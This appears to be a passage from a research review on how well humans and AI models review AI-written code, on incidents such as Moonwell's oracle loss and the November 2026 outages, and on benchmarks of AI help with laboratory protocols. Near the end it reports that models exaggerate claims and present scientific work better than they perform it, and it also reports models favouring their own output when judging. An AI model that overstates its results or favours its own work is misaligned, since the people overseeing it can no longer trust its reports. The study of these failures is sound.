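AI-written changes took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. They received slightly more comments but went through no more rounds of revision. Pull requests with written human comments also became slower across the company. The slowest tenth of these took at least 63 hours before the surge, 114 at the peak and about 73 in 2026. The cutoff for the slowest tenth of all merged pull requests peaked at about 66 hours and then fell, mainly because fewer changes received written human comments.

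Other teams have similar problems. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers described fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews, and those who used AI reviewers did not find it easier to keep up. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people in open-source AI projects reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

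### Why the revert rate is weak evidence

At the company, the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly and did not rise when developers started using AI. He et al. reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it reveals little about subtle flaws.

If a developer there had merged `unpack`, it would have handled every normal archive, and nobody would have had a reason to revert it. A team reverts a change only after somebody notices a problem, traces it to that change and decides to remove the code rather than fix it. An attacker might not find the flaw for years, and the newest changes in the data had hardly any time to cause problems.

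Teams often repair a flaw with a new change instead. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown to 2.6 times their old level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They had no records showing whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. But the researchers couldn't see which files the fixes touched, and another developer might have made the repair.

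Even if the proportion of flawed pull requests stayed the same, 3.1 times as many pull requests would mean about three times as many flawed ones.

### Does review explain the gap between coding and releases?

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Commits, which are saved sets of changes, rose by 40% with autocomplete, 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and 180% with autonomous agents. Releases rose far less, by 30% according to MIT Sloan and 20% according to the trade publication LeadDev. LeadDev also reports 741% more lines of code but only 65% more pull requests.

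Most of the gain therefore disappears before code review, which normally starts after a developer opens a pull request. Review could explain part of the drop from 65% more pull requests to 20% or 30% more releases, but so could testing and decisions about when to release. Some developers may also hold back changes because their reviewers are busy. The study does not separate these causes.

Demirer and colleagues describe human work as a weak link. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, meaning that one can't easily replace the other. In the standard formula for this elasticity, with AI effort A and human effort H given equal weight for illustration, output is

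Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If AI and human effort both start at 1, and only AI effort rises, to 2.8, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by 26%. Human effort here includes much more than review. Review also can't explain why four app marketplaces had more new apps but no increase in total use.

### Human detection and overconfidence

Little is known about what share of the subtle flaws in AI-written code human reviewers catch. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of 50%, but this follows from how the benchmark was built. It contains 1,000 bugs from open-source projects, 500 that people caught in review and 500 that people found after merging. A real detection rate would also have to include bugs that nobody has found.

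People often seem to miss security problems unless prompted to look for them. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), most developers said they did not fully trust AI with security-sensitive code. Yet in the coding sessions, none of the 14 participants mentioned security in their first prompts, and only two noticed unstated security problems on their own.

Controlled experiments from 2026 do not show that AI makes people's code less secure. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026), 159 developers built a small website with user accounts, using the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version or no AI. The researchers told everyone to pay attention to security and checked the programs for five types of weakness. They found no significant difference between the groups, although more experienced programmers wrote more secure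 code. The experiment was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one. A 2022 experiment by Perry and colleagues, with 47 participants and an early OpenAI model, found that people wrote less secure code with AI.

People are overconfident about the security of their code even without AI. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), nobody wrote a fully secure program for either of two tasks, with or without GitHub's Copilot, but most participants believed they had. On one task, three people without Copilot and one with it recognised that their program was insecure. On the other, five people without Copilot and two with it did. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

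These experiments tested people writing code, and people reviewing a colleague's code may be more or less careful. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026) surveyed 269 developers, and the results suggest that developers often trust AI-suggested edits because the edits look plausible, without checking whether they are secure.

### How much AI reviewers catch

AI reviewers have improved quickly. On Yang and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 47.7% of the known bugs in its top five comments. Claude Opus 5, tested after five more months of model development, identified 71.9% and cost about $3 per review. It found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging and 64.2% of those they had missed. On private code from one large company, the models' performance fell by up to 25.5%.

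Yang and colleagues also report that people and Claude Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs in the benchmark. This is the average of 100% for the bugs people had caught and 64.2% for those they had missed, so it also depends on the benchmark's even split between the two groups. The study gives no false-alarm rates. The researchers scored only whether a comment matched the known bug, and other comments may have been right or wrong.

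Agents using six leading models opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. In a task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, the code contradicted the intended behaviour stated in both a code comment and the description of the change, yet every model approved the faulty condition. Running the code might have exposed the difference, but the agents ran code in only about 8% of their steps.

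Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, measured both misses and false alarms. They took 90 AI-written patches for Django, a framework for building websites, that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. They classified 55 as wrong and 35 as correct, using the stronger tests from *SWE-ABS* and a further check of the labels. Three Claude models reviewed each patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before answering.

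| Model | Wrong patches accepted at low / medium / high effort (%) | Correct patches rejected at low / medium / high effort (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67 / 47 / 45 | 6 / 6 / 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65 / 60 / 49 | 6 / 9 / 9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78 / 64 / 51 | 6 / 20 / 11 |

Suppose 167 of 1,000 incoming patches are wrong, about the share that the stronger tests find among Django patches. Opus 5.5 at medium effort would accept 79 of the wrong patches, nearly half, and reject 48 of the correct ones. The share of correct patches among those accepted would rise from 83.3% to 90.9%.

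The miss rates may be too high, because 32 of the 55 wrong patches failed on behaviour that the original request may not have required. Without those 32, it is no longer clear that more effort helps any model. The instructions also told the models to reject patches only for unmet requirements or functional defects and to treat security remarks as feedback, so these rates don't show how often the models would reject a patch with a security hole like the one in `unpack`. The company behind the study also has a commercial interest in the results, since its own tool uses AI reviewers to approve code.

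AI reviewers miss far less on short programs. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, gave six models short Python and Java programs, each with a written requirement. When asked only for a verdict, the models missed 1.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 10.6% of the supposedly correct ones. Further checks found real defects in 79 of the programs labelled correct, and correcting the labels lowered the false-alarm rate to 3.7%. Shen and colleagues instead used patches that had already passed a large project's tests, so the flaws in them are closer to the subtle ones a reviewer has to catch in practice.

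### Whether a model overlooks its own kind of error

*Broken by Default* showed that models can recognise many of their own mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether a different model would find more. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work, ten of them code, that Claude Opus 4.6 had generated. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%.

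GPT-5.4 may be a better reviewer, so this does not prove that Claude has blind spots for its own work. One review by each model did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model from another company, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Song had no raw output from the Claude reviews, which makes the comparison harder to check.

Yang and colleagues found no clear advantage in combining reviews from different models, even though models can differ in which tasks they write secure code for. Three combined reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol identified 68.0% of the bugs that people had caught before merging and 53.6% of those found later. Combined reviews from three different models identified 66.8% and 52.8%.

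A model may also prefer its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found that recent models, tested on tasks from the research group's own work, preferred their own output to better human work. This is a reason not to let a model choose between its own solution and someone else's. However, the tasks were not code reviews, and the finding does not show how often a model misses a bug.

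Some apparent self-preference is a preference for style. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own code over DeepSeek's in 75.2% of pairs, while Gemini chose Claude's code in 63.4% of the same pairs. Claude's extra preference for its own code, compared with Gemini's, essentially disappeared once the researchers made the style and documentation uniform. A reviewer that favours well-documented code could still approve a clearly explained mistake, whoever wrote it.

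### Review practices

The table separates practices with some evidence behind them from those that are only advice.

| Practice | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Keep changes small | AI reviewers catch fewer bugs in large changes, but Yang and colleagues did not test splitting them |
| Use a strong reviewer at medium effort or higher | Supported by the experiment of Shen and colleagues, though many of its labels are debatable |
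| Add a reviewer from a different model | Mixed: Song found a benefit over two reviews by the author model, while Yang and colleagues found none from mixing three models |
| Ask for an explanation and a proposed fix | Useful for repairs, but adds false alarms |
| Give the reviewer knowledge of the project | Advice only |
| Require human sign-off for risky parts | Advice only |

Yang and colleagues found that, among otherwise similar changes, the odds of catching a bug fell by about 41% for each standard deviation increase in the logarithm of the number of changed lines. Small changes also give human reviewers less to read, but splitting a change could hide a flaw that someone can see only by looking at all its parts together.

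Explanations and fixes give the programmer something to check. When Farrag's reviewers correctly rejected a buggy program and proposed a fix, the fix passed the task's tests in 93.1% of cases. But asking for both an explanation and a fix raised the false-alarm rate from 3.7% to 5.9% under the corrected labels. Accepting fixes automatically would be risky, because 35 of 121 proposed edits to programs with no known defect either failed the tests or didn't run.

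Yang and colleagues recommend that an accountable person make the final decision on consequential changes. In contrast, the software firm StrongDM's instructions to its agents forbid human code review altogether, according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Human sign-off is a sensible precaution for code that handles passwords, payments or uploaded files, but none of these studies tested whether it catches more subtle flaws. It can also become a formality, as the many silent approvals at the firm that doubled its output suggest. He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for how thoroughly people review code, decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and track the code that people no longer read.

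## Flaws that reached live systems

On 15 February 2026, a routine upgrade at Moonwell, a lending service for digital currencies, set the price of one currency almost 2,000 times too low. The upgrade had passed automated tests, an AI review, a human review and a vote. The mistake cost Moonwell about $1.78 million, and many people blamed AI because the record of the change listed the model Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author.

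### A missing multiplication at Moonwell

Moonwell's users deposit one digital currency as collateral and borrow another. If the collateral no longer safely covers the loan, anyone can repay some of the debt and take collateral of about the same value in return. Traders call this liquidation, and automated programs compete to do it first.

The service gets its prices from a component called an oracle. The currency in question, cbETH, is a token from the exchange Coinbase that represents ether plus accumulated rewards, so one cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether. Its price in dollars takes one multiplication (the price of ether here follows from the other two figures):

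1.12 ether per cbETH × $1,964 per ether ≈ $2,200 per cbETH

Catenaa's *Moonwell Oracle Error Triggers $1.8M Bad Debt* (2026) relays Moonwell's account that a configuration mistake left out the price of ether, so the oracle reported a value of 1.12 as a price in dollars.

For example, suppose a borrower had deposited 10 cbETH, worth $22,000, and borrowed $10,000. At the false price, the collateral was worth $11.20, so a liquidation program could repay $11.20 of the debt and take all the collateral. The borrower would lose $22,000 of cbETH but keep the $10,000, and the service would still be owed $9,988.80, with nothing to back the debt.

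In all, liquidators took 1,096 cbETH, worth about $2.4 million, for about $1,200 at the false price. Other users deposited a little collateral and borrowed large amounts of cbETH, which the service now priced at almost nothing. Rekt's *Moonwell*, an article on a site for anonymous authors, calls these borrowers a smaller group. But it also lists the unpaid loans by currency, and cbETH made up $1.03 million of the $1.78 million total, so this group probably caused more than half of the service's loss.

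The faulty setting was part of a pull request that changed four files. GitHub's Copilot reviewed all four files and left four comments, none of them about the price. People then reviewed and merged the change, and 99.1% of the votes cast by Moonwell's community were in favour. The tests checked only that the price was above zero, so they accepted 1.12. A test that compared each new price with the market price would have failed.

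### Whether AI wrote the faulty setting

The evidence does not show that Claude made the error. Rekt lists Claude's contributions to the commit: handling one number type, preventing the same oracle from being set up twice, removing an unused import, and checking that prices are above zero. The price setting is not on the list, yet Rekt concludes that "the AI made the error".

Claude may have helped with other parts of the work. According to Web3 Is Going Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*, an AI tool developed at least part of the pull requests. Claude and Copilot both worked on the change, and neither they nor the human reviewers pointed out the mistake.

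Later accounts sound more certain. The OECD lists the case in its database of AI incidents as *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026). The entry's summary, which is labelled as AI-generated, describes Claude as co-author of the faulty code. Anyone counting incidents from such a database would count this one as an AI-written error, although the original evidence is a label on a commit.

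Mikko Ohtamaa, who doubted that AI was to blame, later gave Claude the pull request and asked which oracle address was incorrect and why. He had already told Claude that there was an error and roughly where it was, so even a correct answer would not show that an ordinary AI review could have caught it. His stronger point is that a test for sensible prices would have caught the mistake whoever made it.

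Moonwell's trouble with prices started before this pull request. It had lost about $1.7 million to bad prices in October 2025 and $3.7 million in November. In the November case, an outside price feed valued one token at about 1.65 million ether, according to Web3 Is Going Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction*.

### The US outages of November 2026

In the week after 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email service went down, US aviation authorities halted flights nationwide, and customers of several banks could not use their accounts. Apple Pay and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) also failed. AI could have contributed to such outages by writing faulty code, or by finding so many security flaws that people rushed the fixes and broke something. Ordinary bugs could also have caused some of the outages.

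Most of the reporting was about hurried repairs. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a *Washington Sun* report in which three unnamed people said that bank executives and the NSA had told Congress that rushed fixes caused the outages. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner also linked the NSA and bank outages to badly applied repairs, according to Forlini (2026) in *'A failure of implementation'*. The fact-checking site Crosscheck, in *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026), rated two of the *Sun*'s claims unproven and one misleading, noting that official explanations from the aviation authorities, JPMorgan and the NSA contradict them.

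Six days later, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reported that the bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, attributed its recent glitches to "real-time AI cybersecurity patching". The phrase could mean that AI wrote the repairs or that people were repairing flaws AI had found. The bank had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to repair flaws that Anthropic's model Mythos had exposed, which suggests that people did much of the work.

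Repair teams are under pressure, whatever caused these outages. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 security flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that teams don't always have time to test every update fully, because attackers can exploit a flaw once it is public. A repair that hasn't been fully tested can easily introduce a subtle flaw of its own, by closing the security hole but breaking a system that nobody thought to test.

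Microsoft's outage is the best documented, and it looks like an ordinary bug. The company called it "not related to cyber or AI / agents" in a statement quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*. In its post-incident report, Microsoft (2026) blames a hidden defect in the version of Windows on its email gateway servers. The defect made servers stop responding under heavy load.

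The defect had arrived in a July update and caused no visible trouble for months. On 12 November, traffic from the Teams chat service moved onto the gateways while planned maintenance had reduced their capacity and North American use was at its daily peak. Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026) puts the lost capacity at 14% and reports that more than 80% of the affected servers became unresponsive. Microsoft says its systems can normally cope with all three conditions at once. Its tests might have exposed the defect, but the newer servers in live use were more vulnerable than those in the test laboratories, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*.

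Microsoft made its statement about AI the day after the outage began, before finishing its review, and did not specifically say whether AI had helped write the July update. Nothing suggests that it had, but Microsoft's developers use AI every day, so someone would have to trace the origin of the faulty lines to be sure.

### The Vibe Security Radar

Researchers at Georgia Tech do this kind of tracing for publicly reported vulnerabilities. They find the commit that fixed each vulnerability, then use the project's history to identify the earlier commit that introduced the faulty lines. If that earlier commit carries a sign of an AI tool, such as a co-author label or a bot's email address, a language model examines the code and judges whether the commit caused the vulnerability.

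By 24 March 2026, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* had found 78 such vulnerabilities among 46,831 notices published since May 2025. It rated 43 of them high or critical. One, in the AI assistant OpenClaw, let attackers write files outside a temporary folder, which is essentially the same flaw as the one in `unpack`.

The 78 cases can't be used to estimate what share of all vulnerabilities came from AI-written code. Only 24% of the notices had a known repair, and the method can't trace a vulnerability without one. Many other vulnerabilities may have involved AI that left no identifying mark. Copilot's suggestions inside an editor leave none, while Claude Code signs its commits, which largely explains why Claude Code appears most often. Some developers also delete these marks. The researchers could confirm only about 20 cases in OpenClaw, which has more than 300 security notices and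 relies heavily on AI-written code.

Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, estimates that the true number of cases in open-source software is five to ten times the count, or roughly 400 to 700 (*Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Infosecurity Magazine). The estimate is a guess based on projects like OpenClaw, so it could be far too high or too low. The count excludes flaws in private code, including most banking software.

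The project's code page calls its numbers "a strict lower bound", which is a little too strong because, as Vibe Security Radar acknowledges, the tracing sometimes picks the wrong commit and the language model can misjudge borderline cases. The AI labels can also mislead. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), a study of AI's role in security repairs, warns that such records are self-declared and that a tool's name can match a person's. A label also covers a whole commit, so it can't show who wrote a particular line. At Moonwell, the same label covered Claude's harmless edits.

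*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) notes that developers often mix AI-written and human-written code, which makes later problems harder to attribute. In one project it examined, Copilot introduced a flaw that could have let attackers run their own commands, and a later commit, also written with Copilot's help, removed it.

The radar's monthly count rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March. More AI-written code is the obvious explanation, but more labelled commits or a more active search for vulnerabilities would also raise the count.

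### A survey of 300 engineering leaders

An industry survey from October 2026 gives a much more alarming figure. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% of engineering leaders said their organisation had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. The survey came from Undo, which sells debugging tools and so benefits if people worry about bugs. The respondents were 300 senior leaders at large US and UK companies with complex, critical software, surveyed in July and August 2026.

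The question was whether an organisation had had at least one such incident, not how often AI-written code causes one. Large companies make so many changes that a small risk per change is enough to produce a high figure. Suppose each company made 600 AI-assisted changes in six months, and each change had one chance in 360 of causing an incident. The share of companies with at least one incident would then be

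1 − (359/360)⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 81%.

These numbers are invented, and real companies of this size probably make many more changes. Without a comparable figure for changes written by people, the survey can't show whether AI made incidents more common. The leaders also decided for themselves what counted as "linked" to AI, so Moonwell's managers could reasonably have answered yes, as could those at a bank that had rushed a repair.

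The leaders surveyed estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reaches live systems before engineers fully understand it. If so, their teams depend more on safeguards that work after release.

### Gradual release

A company can limit the damage from an unknown flaw by releasing a change to a few users first. A website might send 1% of its visitors to the new version and, if errors increase, withdraw it before the other 99% see it.

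Moonwell's upgrade took effect across its core markets on two blockchains. The service could have changed one market at a time, with a low limit on borrowing while the new prices were being checked. That would have capped how much cbETH users could borrow, but liquidators could still have seized the existing collateral. A safer method is to calculate the new prices alongside the old ones for a few days without using them. Anyone comparing the two would have seen $1.12 next to $2,200 before any money was at risk.

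Gradual release does little to catch a flaw that appears only under unusual conditions. Microsoft's July update would probably have seemed to work on the first few servers, because the heavy load came four months later. Gradual release is also a poor fit for security fixes, because systems still waiting for the fix remain open to attack.

### Limits on abnormal values

A program can refuse values that are almost certainly wrong. For a price feed, a simple rule accepts a new price only if it differs from the last accepted price by no more than, say, 20%:

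|new price − old price| / old price ≤ 0.2

At Moonwell, the left side would have been 2,198.88 / 2,200, or 0.9995. The program would have rejected the price and could have suspended borrowing and liquidation until a person checked it. The same rule would have stopped the absurd price of November 2025, even though that error came from an outside feed. Of the four safeguards, only this one could have prevented almost the whole loss without anyone noticing the mistake first.

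False alarms are a problem here too, because digital currencies sometimes do lose 20% of their value quickly. A lender that suspends liquidation during a real crash may be left with loans that the collateral no longer covers. A wider limit, such as 50%, would cause fewer suspensions and still catch an error of Moonwell's size.

A limit meant as a safeguard can also be wrong. Value The Markets' *Aave's Oracle Incident Causes $26 Million in Liquidations* describes a case at Aave, another lending service, where an upper limit on a price was set below the true market price. The service therefore undervalued sound collateral, and liquidators seized about 10,938 tokens from 34 accounts. Aave was left with no unpaid loans, but its users needed compensation.

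### Monitoring

Monitoring means watching a live system for signs of trouble, such as a sudden rise in errors or liquidations. Anthias Labs, which managed Moonwell's risks, spotted the wrong price within four minutes. It cut the cbETH borrowing limit to 0.01, which effectively stopped new loans in that currency.

Four minutes is quick for a person, but the liquidation programs had started in the same block, or batch of transactions, as the upgrade. In November 2025, an attacker had needed at most 30 seconds to exploit the bad price. To keep up, monitoring would have to pause the market automatically, which again requires a rule about which values are abnormal.

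Automatic responses can also fail. When Microsoft's gateway servers stopped responding, the service redistributed their traffic to other servers, and the failure spread. *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (Endicott, 2026) lists a failed containment system among the causes.

### Rollback

Rollback means returning to the last version that worked. For most software, a company can do this in minutes if it has kept the old version and the new one hasn't changed the stored data in a way the old one can't read.

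Moonwell could not quickly restore the correct price. Any change to the oracle needed a vote and a waiting period, which together took five days, and nobody could bypass them. The delay gives users time to object or withdraw their money before a harmful change takes effect, but here it also delayed the correction. A service could keep the delay for new changes but give a small group the power to pause a market or return to the previous price source. The group could misuse that power, but it could do much less harm than if it could set any price.

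It is unclear how much a quick rollback would have saved. Rekt reports in one place that liquidators had already taken the 1,096 cbETH when the borrowing limit fell, and in another that liquidations continued afterwards. Restoring the price would not have returned collateral that liquidators had already taken. After the October 2025 loss, Moonwell's community had voted to cover the unpaid loans from the service's reserves, and in February users asked for the same.

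If a security fix that a bank rushed out causes an outage, removing it restores service but reopens the vulnerability, which attackers may already know about. The bank can sometimes turn off only the vulnerable feature while it prepares a better fix, so that customers lose one function but can still access their accounts.

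## Adapting a published laboratory protocol: 149 tasks from working scientists

A change to a laboratory protocol can spoil a later step, much as a hurried software fix can break something nobody thought to test. Biologists constantly make such changes because their laboratory may have a different instrument, another brand of reagent or more samples than the one that published the technique. In *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, Singhal describes scientists swapping reagents for ones they already have and adjusting times and concentrations by trial and error until the technique works.

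Singhal is the president of Benchling, which makes software for recording laboratory work. In August 2026, the company released BenchBench-Protocol, a benchmark that tests how well AI models can help with these changes. The best of nine models earned 59.2% of the available points.

### How one change affects later steps

Suppose a published protocol measures how much protein is in 8 samples. A reagent turns purple in the presence of protein, and the colour deepens with time. The scientist compares the samples with 8 standards, which are solutions with known amounts of protein, and measures each sample and standard twice. That takes (8 + 8) × 2 = 32 wells on a plastic plate. At 0.2 ml of reagent per well, the plate needs 6.4 ml, and the protocol specifies 7 ml to allow about 10% for losses.

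Another laboratory has 40 samples, five times as many, but the same number of standards. It needs to fill (40 + 8) × 2 = 96 wells, which takes 19.2 ml of reagent, or about 21 ml with the allowance. Multiplying the original volume by five would give 35 ml, which is too much. Someone who forgot the standards would mix only 17.6 ml, and the mistake would be easy to see because the reagent would run out after 88 wells.

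The extra wells also change the timing. At five seconds per well, filling 32 wells takes less than three minutes, but filling 96 takes eight. If the scientist fills the standards first, waits 30 minutes and then measures the whole plate, the standards have had up to eight minutes longer to darken than the last samples. Those samples will seem to contain less protein than they do. This flaw is harder to notice because the plate looks normal and the scientist has waited 30 minutes as instructed. A pipette that fills eight wells at once would mostly fix it.

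### From laboratory notebooks to test questions

In *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) compared published protocols with versions that scientists had modified on Benchling for their own experiments. The differences showed what each scientist had changed and which later steps the change affected. The researchers turned these differences into 149 questions based on 96 published protocols, mostly in protein work, cell culture, molecular biology and imaging.

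Each question has a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should cover. At least two scientists reviewed every question and its rubric. All the reviewers had a relevant PhD and at least three years of experience. A question stayed in the benchmark only if it received one of the top two ratings for relevance, scientific soundness, accuracy of the rubric and overall quality.

Only 14 of the questions are mainly about specifying or changing a procedure, and 6 are mainly about a calculation like the one for the reagent. In the largest groups, the model has to check a plan (38), interpret a result (35), work out why an experiment failed (29) or say what to record (23).

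Each model received the scientist's question, the published protocol and access to the web, and wrote a single reply. A grader gave each point in the rubric a mark *s* of 0, 1 or 2, where 1 means partial credit. Each point also has a weight *w* for its importance, and the score is the share of the available marks:

score = Σ *w*·*s* / (2 Σ *w*)

Because a rubric starts from what one scientist did, an equally good but different adaptation could lose marks. The expert review should have reduced this problem but probably didn't remove it.

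### Scores of the nine models

Every model answered every question ten times. The second column gives the average score, and the third gives the expected score if someone always picked the best of the ten answers.

| Model | Average score (%) | Best of ten (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.2 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.1 | 57.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 45.7 | 62.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.3 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.3 | 52.7 |
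| Inkling | 39.4 | 54.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 38.9 | 53.3 |
| GLM 5.2 | 36.9 | 54.9 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 34.1 | 47.6 |

Refusals and badly formatted replies scored zero, which lowered some averages. GLM 5.2 produced unusable replies in 12.1% of attempts, and its usable replies averaged about 42%.

The best-of-ten figures are an upper limit, because a scientist would have to pick the best answer without seeing the rubric. Kimi K3 gains more from selection than GPT-5.6 Sol because its answers vary more in quality. Even with perfect selection, Claude Opus 5 misses about a quarter of the marks.

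GPT-5.6 Terra graded all the answers, including its own. When Sivakumar and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 regrade 20 of the tasks, the average score across all models rose from 41.4% to 47.1%. Opus 5's own score rose the most, from 55.0% to 65.6%. The researchers say they saw no significant difference between the two graders, but their confidence interval for the increase, 3.8 to 7.8 points, excludes zero. The top five models stayed in the same order, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact scores.

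Models were better at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence than at troubleshooting and adaptation, possibly because those kinds of task depend on unwritten knowledge of what an expert would consider the most likely cause or the best approach. Scores varied less by subject, with Opus 5's average in the six largest fields ranging from 56.1% in genomics to 64.0% in molecular biology.

Singhal gives examples of answers that "sound sensible on paper" but overlook how experiments behave. A model might accept a measurement without considering calibration, or treat a sample as pure despite visible evidence that it isn't.

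### What a score of 59% means

A protocol can lose marks and still work, or score higher and give wrong results, so a score of 59.2% does not mean that 41% of the protocols would fail. Suppose a rubric for the protein measurement gives a weight of 5 to mixing enough reagent, 2 to the timing and 3 to recording the change, with each item scored out of 2. An answer that omits only the recording step scores (5 × 2 + 2 × 2) / 20 = 70% and the experiment still works, while one that omits only the timing scores 80% and produces wrong results.

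Sivakumar and colleagues also chose difficult tasks, so the models may do better on the routine adjustments that make up most laboratory work. No human experts took the test, so nobody knows what a good scientist would score. The reviewers judged the questions answerable, but they could see the rubric, which makes that judgment easier to reach. Nobody tested the models' advice in the laboratory, though other researchers have done so in a trial with beginners.

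In ordinary use, a model could also ask the scientist what equipment and samples are available. Similar questions helped a great deal with the software tasks in *SWE-Clar*. *Benchling envisions vibe coding cutting R&D app development time* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Nicholas Larus-Stone, Benchling's head of AI, believes models can already work in the laboratory with the right supporting software and a person to check them. He may be right, but Benchling sells such software, and the benchmark did not test his claim.

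### Plans that have to work as a whole

A benchmark can avoid the problem of partial credit by testing whether a complete plan works. *BenchBench-Cloning* (Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues, 2026) does this for molecular cloning, in which biologists build a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, with a chosen sequence. Its 50 protocol tasks come from real laboratory notebooks. An agent writes the protocol, and a simulator carries it out step by step. The protocol passes only if it yields a single product with exactly the right sequence.

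The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed in 27.0% of attempts, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 19.0%. Given ten attempts per task, Astra solved 36 of the 50 tasks at least once. Of its 365 failed attempts, 246 stopped at a fault in the primers, short pieces of DNA that mark the two ends of the stretch to be copied. Often each primer was suitable on its own, but the two could not work under the same conditions. A simulator simplifies the chemistry, so some rejected protocols might work in the lab and some accepted ones might fail.

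The failed protocols usually read as complete and well reasoned, with plausible primers and a confident justification. Sivakumar and colleagues point out that people with the least bench experience are both the most likely to rely on such advice and the least able to spot the error.

The agents also left out a control that an experiment needed. In one of 15 further tasks, they had to design five plasmids to test how cells read past a stop signal in a gene. Of the 39 sets they submitted, 38 contained four correct plasmids. None contained the fifth, a control that rules out another explanation for the result. A laboratory could have built the four plasmids without trouble and then misinterpreted the experiment.

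*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) includes 14 cloning tasks that also require a complete protocol, which software then checks. In another 125 tasks, the model must identify an error that an expert inserted into a protocol. The benchmark replaces an older one that used multiple-choice questions. With open questions and more realistic material, accuracy fell by 26 to 46 percentage points, depending on the model and type of task. Models had already outperformed humans on the older benchmark's cloning questions, so a high multiple-choice score is weak evidence that a model can write a working protocol.

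### Missing steps and confident reports

In *BioProBench*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2025) asked models to write whole protocols and compared the steps with those in the human-written originals. Software counted two steps as a match if their meanings were similar enough. The best model reproduced 42.8% of the original steps, and only 20% to 32% of the steps the models wrote matched one in the original. The models date from early 2025 or before, so these figures are a poor guide to current models.

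The comparison can also make a valid alternative method look like a list of missing steps, and it may match a step with the wrong temperature because nearly all the words are the same.

Giving a model relevant passages from a library of about 27,000 protocols raised the share of steps reproduced to 62.2%. On 108 questions from another benchmark, the same help raised accuracy only from 60% to 64%.

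Planning before writing can also reduce omissions. *BioMARS 2.0* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first collects the operations, recipes and timings from a published article and arranges them in order. The paper compares it with a simpler retrieval system on 47 tasks, using four models and 376 protocols in total. The average scores, which experts reviewed, were 14.5% to 20.9% higher with planning. For growing retinal tissue from mouse cells, the planned protocol specified 5% oxygen for the first ten days and 20% after that. The simpler system's protocol gave no oxygen level, and a reader who didn't know it mattered would probably have used the normal 20% throughout.

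A broader benchmark suggests that models generally present their scientific work better than they do it. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 178 real requests that people had sent to a scientific AI agent, 59 of them from the life sciences. Three AI judges scored the work out of 10. Every model scored higher on communication than on scientific accuracy, with overall averages of 7.33 and 6.22. The judges noted exaggerated claims in 31.4% of their assessments. Most of the requests did not involve writing protocols, and the judges disagreed widely. The strictest considered 22.2% of the work fully successful, and the most lenient 48.9%.

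### Gaps and errors in human work

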